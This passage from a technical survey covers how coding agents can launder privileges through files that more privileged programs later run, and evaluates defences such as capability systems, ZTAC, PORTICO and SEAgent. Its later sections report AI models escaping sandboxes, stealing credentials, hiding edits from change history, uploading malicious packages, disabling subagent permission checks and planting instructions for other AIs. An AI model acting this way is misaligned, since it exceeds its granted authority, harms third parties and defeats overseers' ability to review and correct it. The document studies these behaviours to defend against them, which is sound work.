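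Summaries create a related problem. If a model condenses a user's message and a stranger's web page into one paragraph, a cautious system must label the whole paragraph untrusted, including any permission the user really gave, while a less cautious system must guess the source of each sentence. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that agents had reworded or carried through memory, and most of its 16 false alarms involved text that was merely on the same topic or that the model could have known already. Dabirsiaghi's check on compacted conversations avoids some of this guessing by keeping the user's original messages for comparison. The *Kairos* paper describes tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem.

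Even a perfect record of what influenced an agent would not show that its action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what caused an agent's action from what supported it. A false memory may cause an agent to delete a file without being a good reason to delete it. An investigator needs the causal record to find the false memory, and separate evidence to determine whether anyone had authorised the deletion.

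### Who may endorse

Endorsement makes a label system usable, but whoever endorses the data must judge whether it is safe. Prudentia can ask a person to endorse untrusted data before the model opens it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again, whereas approving each action separately would take ten decisions.

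One careful decision may well be better than ten made with little thought, but the endorsement covers the whole email, including any instruction the user overlooks. The experiments had no human participants, so they did not test this. The researchers assumed that people would approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones, which the evidence on approval fatigue gives reason to doubt. They suggest that prompts display the data's origin and label, which an attacker cannot alter.

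An attacker might also influence what is considered for endorsement. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines "robust endorsement" as a requirement that untrusted data must not determine whether an endorsement takes place. Otherwise one endorsement might lead to another, until something harmful is labeled trusted. The paper adds a mark for values that have already been endorsed, and uses it in programming rules that prevent such cascades.

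For the nightly script, the agent should not be able to grant the endorsement or edit the label. *MemLineage* criticises NeuroTaint for saving labels without cryptographic protection, since somebody who can write to the memory store might change them. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed report any protection against tampering with their records.

### From a record to a block

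NeuroTaint and Agent-Warden both record what happened but do not stop the action. If the nightly job deletes the system files at midnight, the files are lost even if the graph of the cause is accurate.

A record can still be very useful for investigating an attack. Khan could not confirm how somebody had tampered with Cline's cache, and a reliable history of what wrote each cached file might have settled the question. A record may also arrive early enough to prevent harm. NeuroTaint's analysis takes about a quarter of a second per run, so a warning about the agent's afternoon edit could reach the administrator long before midnight.

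Using the record to block the script would require the scheduler or kernel to check the script's mark before running it. Cui and colleagues propose adding this kind of check through Linux's existing security hooks, but they have not built it. Agent-Warden's mark would first need more detail, because it shows only that an agent may have influenced a file, not what the agent had permission to do or whether anyone has since endorsed the change.

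False connections would also do more harm if a mark could stop a job from running. Agent-Warden deliberately marks a parent process whenever a marked child ends, even if the parent never used the child's output. Occasionally the parent may be systemd, the program that starts most background services on many Linux machines, and its mark might then spread to services unrelated to the agent. A false mark in a log is a nuisance for the investigator, but one that blocks jobs might cancel the night's backups.

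## Capability security and confinement

Capability security limits a program's authority to the objects it has been given references to. A harmful line in a script may therefore run on schedule but be unable to delete anything. Taint tracking can show that an agent touched the script, but an administrator's scheduled job would still run it with full authority.

### Names that carry rights

Under ambient authority, a program requests a file by name, and the operating system checks only whether the program's account may open it. A capability combines an object's name with the right to use it, and a program cannot forge one. Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Similarly, a Unix process can pass a file it has opened to another process, which can then use the file even if its own account could not have opened it.

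With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would work like this:

1. Staff give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and no general right to write in the system directory.
2. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it.
3. The compiler writes the statistics using the staff's capability and the debugging output using the user's.

A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, and typing the file's name does not grant one. The compiler needs no list of sensitive files and never has to specify whose authority it is using, because each capability already determines that. Hardy adds that systems built this way were usually smaller than ordinary ones, since capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to traditional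 protections suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. That warning applies to coding agents, which run almost entirely on systems with ordinary user accounts.

Agent developers sometimes use "capability" more loosely, to mean any tool an agent has. The refund tool Mellafe Zuvic describes is not a capability in Hardy's sense, because the model supplies the account number as plain text and the right to pay comes from the application's payment key. Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks the values in each call against limits that the operator sets and the model cannot influence. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal. Somebody has to keep the list of approved accounts up to date, but this is reasonable for payments because a business usually knows whom it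 pays.

### What must change for the nightly script

Hardy's remedy works because the user who chooses a file must also supply the right to write to it. The agent in the nightly-script example doesn't choose a file, and the job already has the rights it needs. Replacing the administrator's account with a capability for the system folder would change nothing if the job passed that capability to the script.

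Capabilities help here for another reason. In a capability system, a new program starts with only the rights that somebody chooses to give it, whereas a child process on Linux gets the authority of its parent's account by default. To protect the system folder, the following would have to change:

1. The scheduler starts the script without the administrator's authority.
2. The administrator gives the script a capability for the project folder only.
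3. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, does any necessary work on system files.
4. Anyone who adds a step that needs access to something else has to supply a capability for it.

The agent can still add its line, and the script still runs at midnight. But the deletion fails, because the administrator did not supply a capability for the system folder and the agent has none. Gallo's rule gives the same result, but applying it requires tracing the job's causes to work out what authority they share, which is unnecessary here. The deletion fails whether the edit came from an injection, the agent's own initiative or an accident.

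The arrangement is weaker if the script needs system access. Suppose it must delete old logs from the system folder. The administrator could give it a capability for a small program that deletes logs more than 30 days old and does nothing else. An agent that edits the script could then delete those logs at the wrong time, but could not change anything else in the folder.

Administrators can get much of this benefit on ordinary Linux by running the job under a separate account that can change only the project folder. This takes a few minutes for one job. It is much harder for a developer's whole machine, because editors, test runners and build tools are designed to run under the developer's own account, and somebody would have to decide what access each one needs.

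### Can a right ever leak?

Before giving an agent write access to a folder, an administrator might want to know whether any sequence of steps could end with the agent able to delete system files. Computer scientists studied this question in the 1970s using an access matrix, which has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object:

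| | Project folder | System folder |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | none |
| Nightly job | read, run | read, delete |

The system also has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, changes the matrix by adding or removing rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. Let M₀ be the starting matrix and M₀[s, o] the set of rights that subject s has over object o. A right r can leak to s if r ∉ M₀[s, o] but some sequence of commands leads to a matrix Mₙ in which r ∈ Mₙ[s, o].

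In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no general procedure can decide this for every system. Their proof shows that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Rothstein (2005), in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, presents the argument in this form. In outline:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
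2. Another right links each square to the next, so that the squares stay in order.
3. A further right marks which square the machine is reading and what state the machine is in.
4. Each of the machine's instructions becomes a command that checks these rights and rewrites them. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.
5. One last command adds the right r if the machine reaches its final state.

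The right r therefore leaks exactly when the machine stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. A procedure that could always determine whether r leaks would also determine whether the machine stops, so no such procedure can exist.

The result rules out a checker that gives a correct answer for every possible set of commands, but people can still prove particular systems safe. The question also becomes decidable if each command may make only one change to the matrix. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in the original analysis of how hard that restricted case is. But a system with this restriction is too limited for most practical purposes. For example, it could not create a file and give its creator access in the same command.

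The take-grant model is a more useful restriction. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder also presented a system in 1976 in which a program can settle the question in time proportional to the system's size. The model represents a system as a diagram whose arrows show who has which rights over what. Besides ordinary rights such as "read", an arrow can carry the special rights "take" and "grant". If x has "take" over y, x may copy any right that y has. If x has "grant" over y, x may give y any right that x has. The only other rules let subjects create new objects and give up rights.

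In the simplest version, where every point in the diagram is an active subject, x can obtain a right over z if both of the following are true:

- Somebody already has that right over z.
- A chain of take and grant arrows connects x to that somebody, whichever way the arrows point.

The direction does not matter because the model assumes all subjects will cooperate to pass the right along. This assumption is pessimistic for people but fair for a scheduled job, which runs whatever is in its script.

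The model can therefore be adapted to privilege laundering by drawing a take arrow from the agent to any program that runs files the agent can write. In the nightly-script example, the agent never acquires the job's rights, since the job uses them on the agent's behalf, but the effect on the system folder is the same. A search would follow the arrow from the agent to the job, find that the job can delete system files, and raise a warning before the agent had edited anything. Longer paths are no harder to find, such as one where the agent can write a test that a build program runs, and the build program can write a file that the nightly job runs.

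A complete diagram is hard to draw in practice. Few people would have thought to draw an arrow from Cursor's agent to the Python extension before Pillar's researchers tested it. The search cannot follow a missing arrow, so a search that finds no leaks is only as reliable as the list of programs behind it. A complete diagram of a typical developer's machine, however, would connect the agent to the developer's account by many routes, and the search would correctly report that nearly everything can leak. That result would still help an administrator see which connections to remove first, but it would not reassure them.

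### ZTAC: check the object, not the name

Some recent designs apply these ideas to coding agents. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many published exploits against these agents share one cause. A check approves a name, such as a file path or a command, and a later step connects that name to something that was never checked. For example, a file with a harmless name may be a link to a file of passwords, and a folder with an ordinary name may contain settings that Git will apply.

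Commey's prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), takes away nearly all of the agent's ambient authority. The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell, where it cannot open the project's files, use the network or start other programs. It can only send requests to a trusted program called the broker, which handles each request in six stages:

1. **Authenticate.** The broker checks which cell sent the request and refuses copies of earlier requests.
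2. **Resolve.** It works out which object the request would actually reach, for example by following links to the real file.
3. **Decide.** It compares that object with its policy, which can allow the request, refuse it or require approval.
4. **Gate.** If the request needs approval, the broker holds it and shows a reviewer the real object as well as the agent's stated reason.
5. **Execute.** It carries out the request, checking that it has reached the object it authorised. Any program it starts runs in a sandbox built from the same policy.
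6. **Record.** It adds signed entries to a log in which later changes are detectable.

A ZTAC approval covers one request from one cell for one object, works once and expires after ten minutes. For a Git commit, it also covers the exact changes waiting to go into the commit. This goes further than Wang's Approval Token, which ties an approval to the details of a call but not to the object the call will reach. An early version of ZTAC had the same gap. A reviewer could approve reading a test certificate, and the agent could then point the certificate's name at a file of secrets before using the approval. Commey found and fixed eight flaws in the prototype. Seven were mismatches between names and objects, which ZTAC was designed to prevent.

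Commey tested ZTAC and several simpler designs against 74 scripted attacks, including replays of ten published incidents, and judged each attack by its actual effect. In the eight handoff attacks, the agent planted a file for a program outside the sandbox to run later.

| Defence | All 74 attacks: succeeded | All 74: held for review | 8 handoff attacks: succeeded | 8 handoffs: held for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
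| None | 74 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| The same list, plus a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| ZTAC's broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 0 | 5 |

The command sandbox stopped none of the handoffs, because it lets the agent write anywhere in the project and does not control what other programs do there later. ZTAC blocked three and held five for review, depending on how the agent made the change. When the agent requests a write to a sensitive file through the broker, a reviewer can approve or reject it. A program started by the agent cannot send such a request, so its write fails.

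Nobody acted on the five held requests in the test, so they should not count as attacks that ZTAC stopped. Their outcome would depend on a reviewer, and reviewers approve many requests that they should refuse. ZTAC gives reviewers a better chance of deciding correctly by showing which file is really involved. When Commey removed the approval requirement, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from any single change.

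ZTAC recognises handoffs from a list of files that other programs are known to run. The list is fairly robust. For instance, it identifies a virtual environment by the files that make it work, so renaming the folder does not get around the rule. But Commey acknowledges that the list will miss any program nobody has thought of, and that no list can deal with an agent's edits to build files and tests, which can be judged only by review.

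The two successful attacks disguised a secret to get it past a scanner, then sent it to a website that the policy allowed. ZTAC controls where data may go but not what it means, so stopping such leaks would require information-flow tracking or a policy that never gives one cell both a secret and a way to send it out.

This protection interferes with some legitimate work. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, while the designs without a broker completed all 46. It completed only four of seven longer workflows. The other three needed to create a virtual environment, start further processes during a build, or use a form of commit that ZTAC does not support. Build tools routinely start other processes, so that restriction would be a serious obstacle for many projects. Speed is a smaller concern, since the broker added about four milliseconds to a minimal request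 and less than 20 to the programs Commey measured.

Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, used one small Python project on macOS, and sent scripted requests instead of running a real agent. The command sandbox approximated those in commercial products. The results are good evidence that a sandbox around commands does not address handoffs, but weaker evidence of how well ZTAC would withstand attacks that Commey did not anticipate.

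### Rights that end with the task

An agent can also keep a capability after the reason for granting it has ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that gives a coding agent access to a file for one part of a task and then revokes that access.

Suppose an agent has to add a time limit to one source file and carry the change through to a second. At first it has access only to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks a contract written before the task began. The contract allows access to this file when needed, so PORTICO issues temporary handles, which work like capabilities for reading and editing it. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handles, and any later attempt to use them fails. PORTICO bases this decision on the test program's result, regardless of whether the agent says it has finished or still needs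 access.

The main comparison tested PORTICO against an otherwise identical system that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both systems completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused all ten times and the comparison system never refused. In six further tests, the agent tried to write using an expired handle, which PORTICO blocked every time and the comparison system always allowed. These results are close to what the two designs guarantee, so they mainly confirm that PORTICO works as intended. They do not measure how often agents would misuse old access in ordinary work.

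PORTICO's main drawback was that it left more tasks unfinished. On one set of coding tasks, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of allowed tools. A version that could not grant extra access completed only 21%, so temporary grants recovered most of what strict limits had lost. In a supplementary test on real software projects with several models, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version that never withdrew access succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long it takes to write a good contract, which may be the largest drawback in practice.

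Withdrawing a right prevents delayed execution only if the later action still needs that right. In the earlier example, an agent has access to a database for one afternoon and leaves behind a job to change it a week later. If the job has to present the agent's handle, it fails because the handle has been revoked. But a line the agent added to the nightly script runs with the administrator's authority, so it still runs after the agent loses write access to the script.

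Even when the later action does depend on the agent's permission, a scheduler cannot always decide correctly by looking at current access. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export. Before the export runs, the organisation withdraws the permission it had given to the agent's manager. If the agent's permission came only from the manager, the export must not run. If the organisation had also authorised the agent directly, the export may still run. Before the withdrawal, checking only who can do what gives the same result in both cases.

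The system therefore needs a record of who granted each permission. Choi and colleagues prove that with N people or agents below the organisation, at least N(N − 1)/2 independent yes-or-no facts about past grants can affect later decisions without changing anybody's current access. For ten people or agents, that is 45 facts. A database can easily store them, but relying on a model to remember them is risky. Four models that saw only a short extract of the events answered at most two of 16 paired cases correctly. When ordinary software supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 right.

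### Rules the agent cannot change

Someone who has a capability can often pass it on. Mandatory access control adds rules for the whole system that individual users and programs cannot override. Ji and colleagues apply this to agents in a framework called SEAgent. It labels each tool, agent and database, for example by whether its content is trustworthy and how much harm a tool could do. While agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between them. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden patterns.

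One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an untrusted agent to a sensitive tool, however many other agents lie in between. In the paper's example, a web-search agent from an unknown source cannot unlock the front door, so it asks a trusted smart-lock agent to do it. Existing multi-agent frameworks carried out the request, and the paper lists no patches for them. SEAgent blocked it because the graph showed where the request had started. This is a good defence against confused deputies within a group of agents, although Ji and colleagues tested that kind of attack only in a case study.

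They tested prompt injection much more thoroughly. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, which separates tools from one another, and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of another benchmark, InjecAgent, attacks succeeded against unprotected agents in 7% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of attack, and again never against SEAgent.

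SEAgent also interfered little with normal work. In one test of single-agent tasks, it was slightly more accurate than the unprotected agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, and less accurate on those that needed two (71% against 79%). It wrongly blocked only two tasks, in which an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to use a sensitive tool. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also let a stranger's text influence sensitive actions.

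SEAgent's labels do not change while the agent runs, and it allows any action that no rule forbids. Users can also permanently allow a pattern after a single prompt, which brings back the problem of approvals that last too long. For delayed execution, the main limitation is that SEAgent monitors only its own agents and tools. It could block the edit to the nightly script if untrusted text had led to it, but if it allowed the edit, it could not monitor or block what the scheduler did at midnight.

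Linux can enforce similar rules on every program. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes type enforcement, in which an administrator assigns each running program to a domain and each file to a type, and lists what each domain may do to each type. The kernel refuses anything not listed. SELinux, a security system for Linux, can also move a program into a different domain according to the type of file it runs from. For the nightly script, the administrator could give one type to every file the agent can write, and have any program run from those files enter a domain that can change only the project folder. The script would then run without the administrator's authority, whoever had edited it.

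Roy wanted to let a compiler read confidential source files while preventing a coding agent from reading them. Ordinary permission rules and sandboxes could not express this, because they specify commands and file paths, not the program that will use the contents. Five of 15 ways the agent might have obtained the files got past both. Roy worked out most of these by reasoning and tried only two. Type enforcement could express the rule, but it needs control of the host machine, which many researchers and developers do not have.

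They could instead put the files behind a trusted broker that builds the program for the agent. Roy points out that replying only "passed" or "failed" keeps the files safe but prevents the agent from reading the error messages it needs to fix its mistakes. A broker that returns the full messages may reveal the confidential lines. ZTAC's unfinished workflows show the same trade-off, since a coding agent is useful largely because it can build, fail and try again without waiting for a person.

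### Is confinement enough?

All these designs are complicated. An alternative is a single, very strong sandbox, and the case for it is better than the published failures suggest. Privilege laundering requires a later executor with more authority than the agent. If the developer's editor, build tools and tests all ran inside the agent's sandbox, none of them would have more authority than the agent. Nobody would need a list of dangerous files, and the protection would not depend on the model's judgement or a reviewer's attention.

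One objection to confinement is that the boundary may fail. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports on a security test whose author concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. This matters most for the most capable models, and it is a reason to build better sandboxes rather than to abandon confinement.

Shared services are a more basic problem. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026; quoted in Willison 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. This can happen even if each sandbox works perfectly. Green expects that email, chat messages and shared documents could play the same role for personal agents. A designer could remove the cache, but blocking personal agents from reading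 and sending messages would defeat much of their purpose.

The strongest reason to doubt that confinement is enough is that people want to use what agents produce. Code that never leaves the sandbox is of little use to the developer who asked for it. Once it leaves, it may run on a company's servers with access to customer data, where the agent's sandbox does not restrict it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes a trend towards more access. By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic argues that failures have become less likely but could do more damage, and that people now give up more by not using agents. The company sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its own developers' behaviour is good evidence that demand for access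 is real.

Confinement can be enough when a program outside can fully check the agent's output. An agent that searches for a mathematical proof, for example, needs to send out only the proof, and a small proof checker can accept or reject it without running anything the agent wrote. Few coding tasks are like this, because tests can show that a program does what it should in certain cases but not that it does nothing else.

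For most coding agents, a strong sandbox is necessary but solves only part of the problem. It can replace dozens of automatic handoffs, most of which the developer has never heard of, with a few deliberate ones, such as merging a change or releasing a new version. Reviewers can give those few decisions more attention. They will still miss some harmful changes, so the amount of authority the code receives afterwards matters. A new feature that formats dates, for example, needs no access to the payment system, even if a maintainer has read and approved every line.

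## What tests and incidents show about agents acting unprompted

In most of the handoffs so far, researchers arranged for an agent to write a particular file. Those experiments show what an agent can cause, but not how often it would cause it without an attacker. The best evidence on that comes from AI developers' reports about their own models and from a British government test in which agents acted against real people.

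According to these sources, agents seldom exceed their authority in ordinary use, but some models do so quite often in tests designed to tempt them. Most of the published rates combine all kinds of overreach and don't count privilege laundering separately. The individual incidents better show how much of the behaviour is delayed or indirect.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known episode in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, is a sandbox escape before the model's release. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape and send a message to a researcher, and it did so through a direct exploit. It then posted details of the exploit on public websites, which nobody had asked for. Neither action was privilege laundering, because the model acted directly both times and didn't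 need a later executor.

The Mythos Preview system card also describes earlier versions that searched for credentials and obtained some that Anthropic had withheld, including those for messaging and source-control services. These cases don't meet the definition's second and third conditions, because an agent that uses a stolen credential exceeds its authority directly, without leaving an artifact for a more privileged program to run.

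Two other episodes are closer to privilege laundering. In one, Futurism reports, the model found an exploit that let it edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the change history. If the model changed a file it was allowed to write, and a program with more privileges then made the forbidden edit by running that file, all four conditions hold. If the model used a flaw to write to the protected files directly, it was an ordinary exploit. Either way, the concealment is worrying, because a reviewer who relies on the change history can't make a fresh decision about an edit missing from it.

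In the other episode, the model altered a running MCP server, a program that connects agents to outside tools. Anything the server then did would have used the server's own authority. But an agent normally isn't permitted to change a running program, so the episode probably doesn't meet the second condition.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that earlier versions of the model took forbidden actions and tried to hide them in less than 0.001% of interactions. It also says the most severe incidents all happened before Anthropic's most effective training changes. According to the card, the rate may be higher where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

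### Incidents on the open internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Breaking into a system is a direct exploit, so the access alone is not privilege laundering.

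Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a closer case. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, believing it was in a simulation. The upload itself gave the model no authority over anyone's computer, but if somebody installed the package, its code would run with that person's authority and without their informed agreement. That would meet all four conditions, despite the model's mistaken belief. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 now has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

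OpenAI disclosed an incident in the same month. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The group counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including an attempt to tamper with a build pipeline. The escape and break-in were direct exploits. The attempted tampering resembles privilege laundering because the pipeline would have run the models' changes with its own authority. But the models had no right to be in those systems, so they were not using a permitted write to cause a forbidden effect.

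The malicious pull request that a maintainer refused came from tests by Britain's AISI. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

AISI highlights four kinds of behaviour, and all of them depended on somebody or something else acting on what the agent had produced:

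- The agent tried to get the maintainer to merge its code. The maintainer refused, so no later executor ran it and the third condition failed.
- It sent people messages and files, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it inside an isolated environment, where it could not use that person's ordinary access.
- It placed instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. This would have been privilege laundering through text if a system with more authority had obeyed.
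- It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found these and used them.

The last behaviour had a delayed effect, because what one agent left behind changed what later agents did. It does not fit the definition, since the later agents were working on the same challenge and had no more authority than the first. But it shows that agents in separate runs can influence one another without anyone planning it. Green observed the same thing in agents that shared a package cache.

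None of these four behaviours is a confirmed case of privilege laundering, mostly because the last step failed or gave the agent no added authority. But when agents could not do something directly, they repeatedly tried to get a person or another program to do it, which suggests that indirect action is more than a minor variant.

Agents have also misled people inside an organisation. Anthropic's case studies include agents that hid a code change or steered a human coworker against the user's instructions. A coworker misled in this way could later execute an action for the agent, like the administrator who trusts an agent's summary.

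### What the rates measure

When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in routine work, it found the model working around restrictions, or starting subagents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The model did so to finish the user's task. Starting such a subagent fits the definition of privilege laundering if the subagent does something the main agent would have needed approval to do.

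A rate per completion can make a problem look rarer than it would to a user, because a completion is a single response from the model and a long session may contain hundreds. If each session had 200 completions and incidents were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% per completion would affect about 2% of sessions. The real share is likely to be lower because incidents probably cluster.

Developers also test models in situations where overreach is easy and useful. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help the model finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models.

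*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers results on what a model uses once it gets outside a weakened sandbox. The low figure for Mythos 5.2 is compatible with Siren's higher ones, because a model may look outside the sandbox without using what it finds.

| Setting | Model | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal use | Mythos 5.1 | Working around restrictions, or subagents without permission checks | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |
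| Siren | Recent Claude models | Reaching outside the sandbox | A fifth to a third of cases |
| Weakened sandbox | Mythos 5.2 | Using credentials or files from outside | 3.1% of scenarios |
| Weakened sandbox | Opus 5.5 | The same | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 | The same | 39% of scenarios |
| British challenge with internet access | Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 runs |
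| British challenge with internet access | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 1 of 35 runs |
| British challenge with internet access | Five other models | The same | 0 of 44 runs |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour considerably between model versions. The 3.1% is not the breach rate for ordinary sessions, because most sessions don't offer both a gap in the sandbox and something useful outside it. The tests also count what the agent itself takes from outside, so they might not count an agent that stayed inside the sandbox and edited a script for a privileged job to run later.

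Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the British figure of nine runs out of 43, or about 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%. But they were not fully independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

The agents had open internet access, and the misuse filters were disabled. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.

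Clear instructions seem to help. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report gaps. These measures reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Some overreach may therefore happen because the agent is unsure what it is allowed to do. Instructions are a weaker safeguard against a model that understands the limit and ignores it.

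### Measuring what happens after the session

A test for delayed effects cannot stop when the agent does. In the nightly-script example, a test that ended in the afternoon would record a small edit inside the project folder and no harm. A more suitable test would work roughly as follows:

1. Record the machine's files, settings, scheduled jobs and permissions before the agent starts.
2. Give the agent an ordinary task, let it finish, and record what has changed.
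3. Run the programs that might use those changes. This could mean triggering the nightly job, reopening the editor, building the project and starting a new agent session.
4. Record what those programs do and whose authority they use.
5. Restore the starting conditions, remove only the agent's change, and run the same programs again.

Commey's tests of ZTAC followed part of this approach by judging handoffs according to what a program outside the sandbox actually did.

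The second run is needed to attribute an effect to the original write. Suppose E is the deletion of a system file. The effect of the agent's change is:

P(E | change kept) − P(E | change removed)

P(E | change kept) is the probability of the deletion with the agent's change in place, and P(E | change removed) is the probability without it. If the nightly job deletes the file in both runs, the difference is zero and the agent did not cause the deletion. If the job deletes the file only when the change is present, the difference is one. Testers can use a provenance record to find the relevant write, but they need the comparison to tell whether that write caused the deletion.

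One pair of runs may be enough for a scheduled script, which normally does the same thing each time. A later agent session needs many pairs, because a model may follow a stored note in one run and raise doubts about it in the next.

The result also depends on which programs the testers include and how long they wait. A test with no scheduled jobs can't show an agent handing work to one. Testers can shorten the wait by moving the clock forward or triggering jobs by hand, but they would still miss a change that takes effect only when somebody releases the software months later.

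Harmless sessions are just as important for comparison, since coding agents constantly change files that other programs run. A detector that reported every such change would flag the edit to the nightly script, but also almost every legitimate bug fix. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a laundered effect, and a detector catches all of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 10,000 sessions, it would raise about 101 alarms, about 100 of them false.

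Anthropic found three of its four internet break-ins in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, for a Claude model to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, or about one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts.

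That search is good evidence that serious cases of this kind were rare in the material, but it is much weaker evidence about delayed execution on a developer's machine. The software searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and an edit to a local script may not contain any. An agent's transcript also ends when the agent stops, so it would not normally show what a scheduled job did later. The same limitation applies to AISI's review of old tests, which has covered about 40,000 transcripts so far, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

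An agent's artifacts can also outlast a successful intervention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a sensible response to a direct escape, but ending the task doesn't delete files the agent wrote earlier, so testers should also check what remains and remove anything unsafe.

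### Why single actions can look harmless

Reviewers, whether people or models, often judge each action separately. In the nightly-script example, the agent's edit and the scheduled run each look normal, but the danger comes from the combination.

A reviewer can't recognise privilege laundering from the text of an edit alone, just as they can't from the text of a command awaiting approval. They also need to know about the job, and perhaps about earlier edits that are harmless except in combination.

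The 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted formed a few connected lines of activity, most of them by one agent. Counting each action separately makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was, and reviewing each one alone might miss what the agent was trying to do.

Reviewing the whole history of every session would take a lot of work and produce more false connections. It may be easier to compare the state of the machine before and after a session, and check whether the agent can now cause anything that it couldn't before. The reviewer would only have to work out whether a privileged program will now run something different, not the purpose of every step. This still requires a reasonably complete list of privileged programs, which few developers have.

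### Control evaluations

The tests above measure how a model tends to behave. A capability test measures what it can do if told to try. AISI has published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox that sits inside a second, stronger one. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards would hold if the agent were trying to cause harm.

Testers typically have a model or a person play a hostile agent in a contained copy of the real system. They measure how often the agent causes the harmful effect, how often the safeguards stop or detect it, and how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

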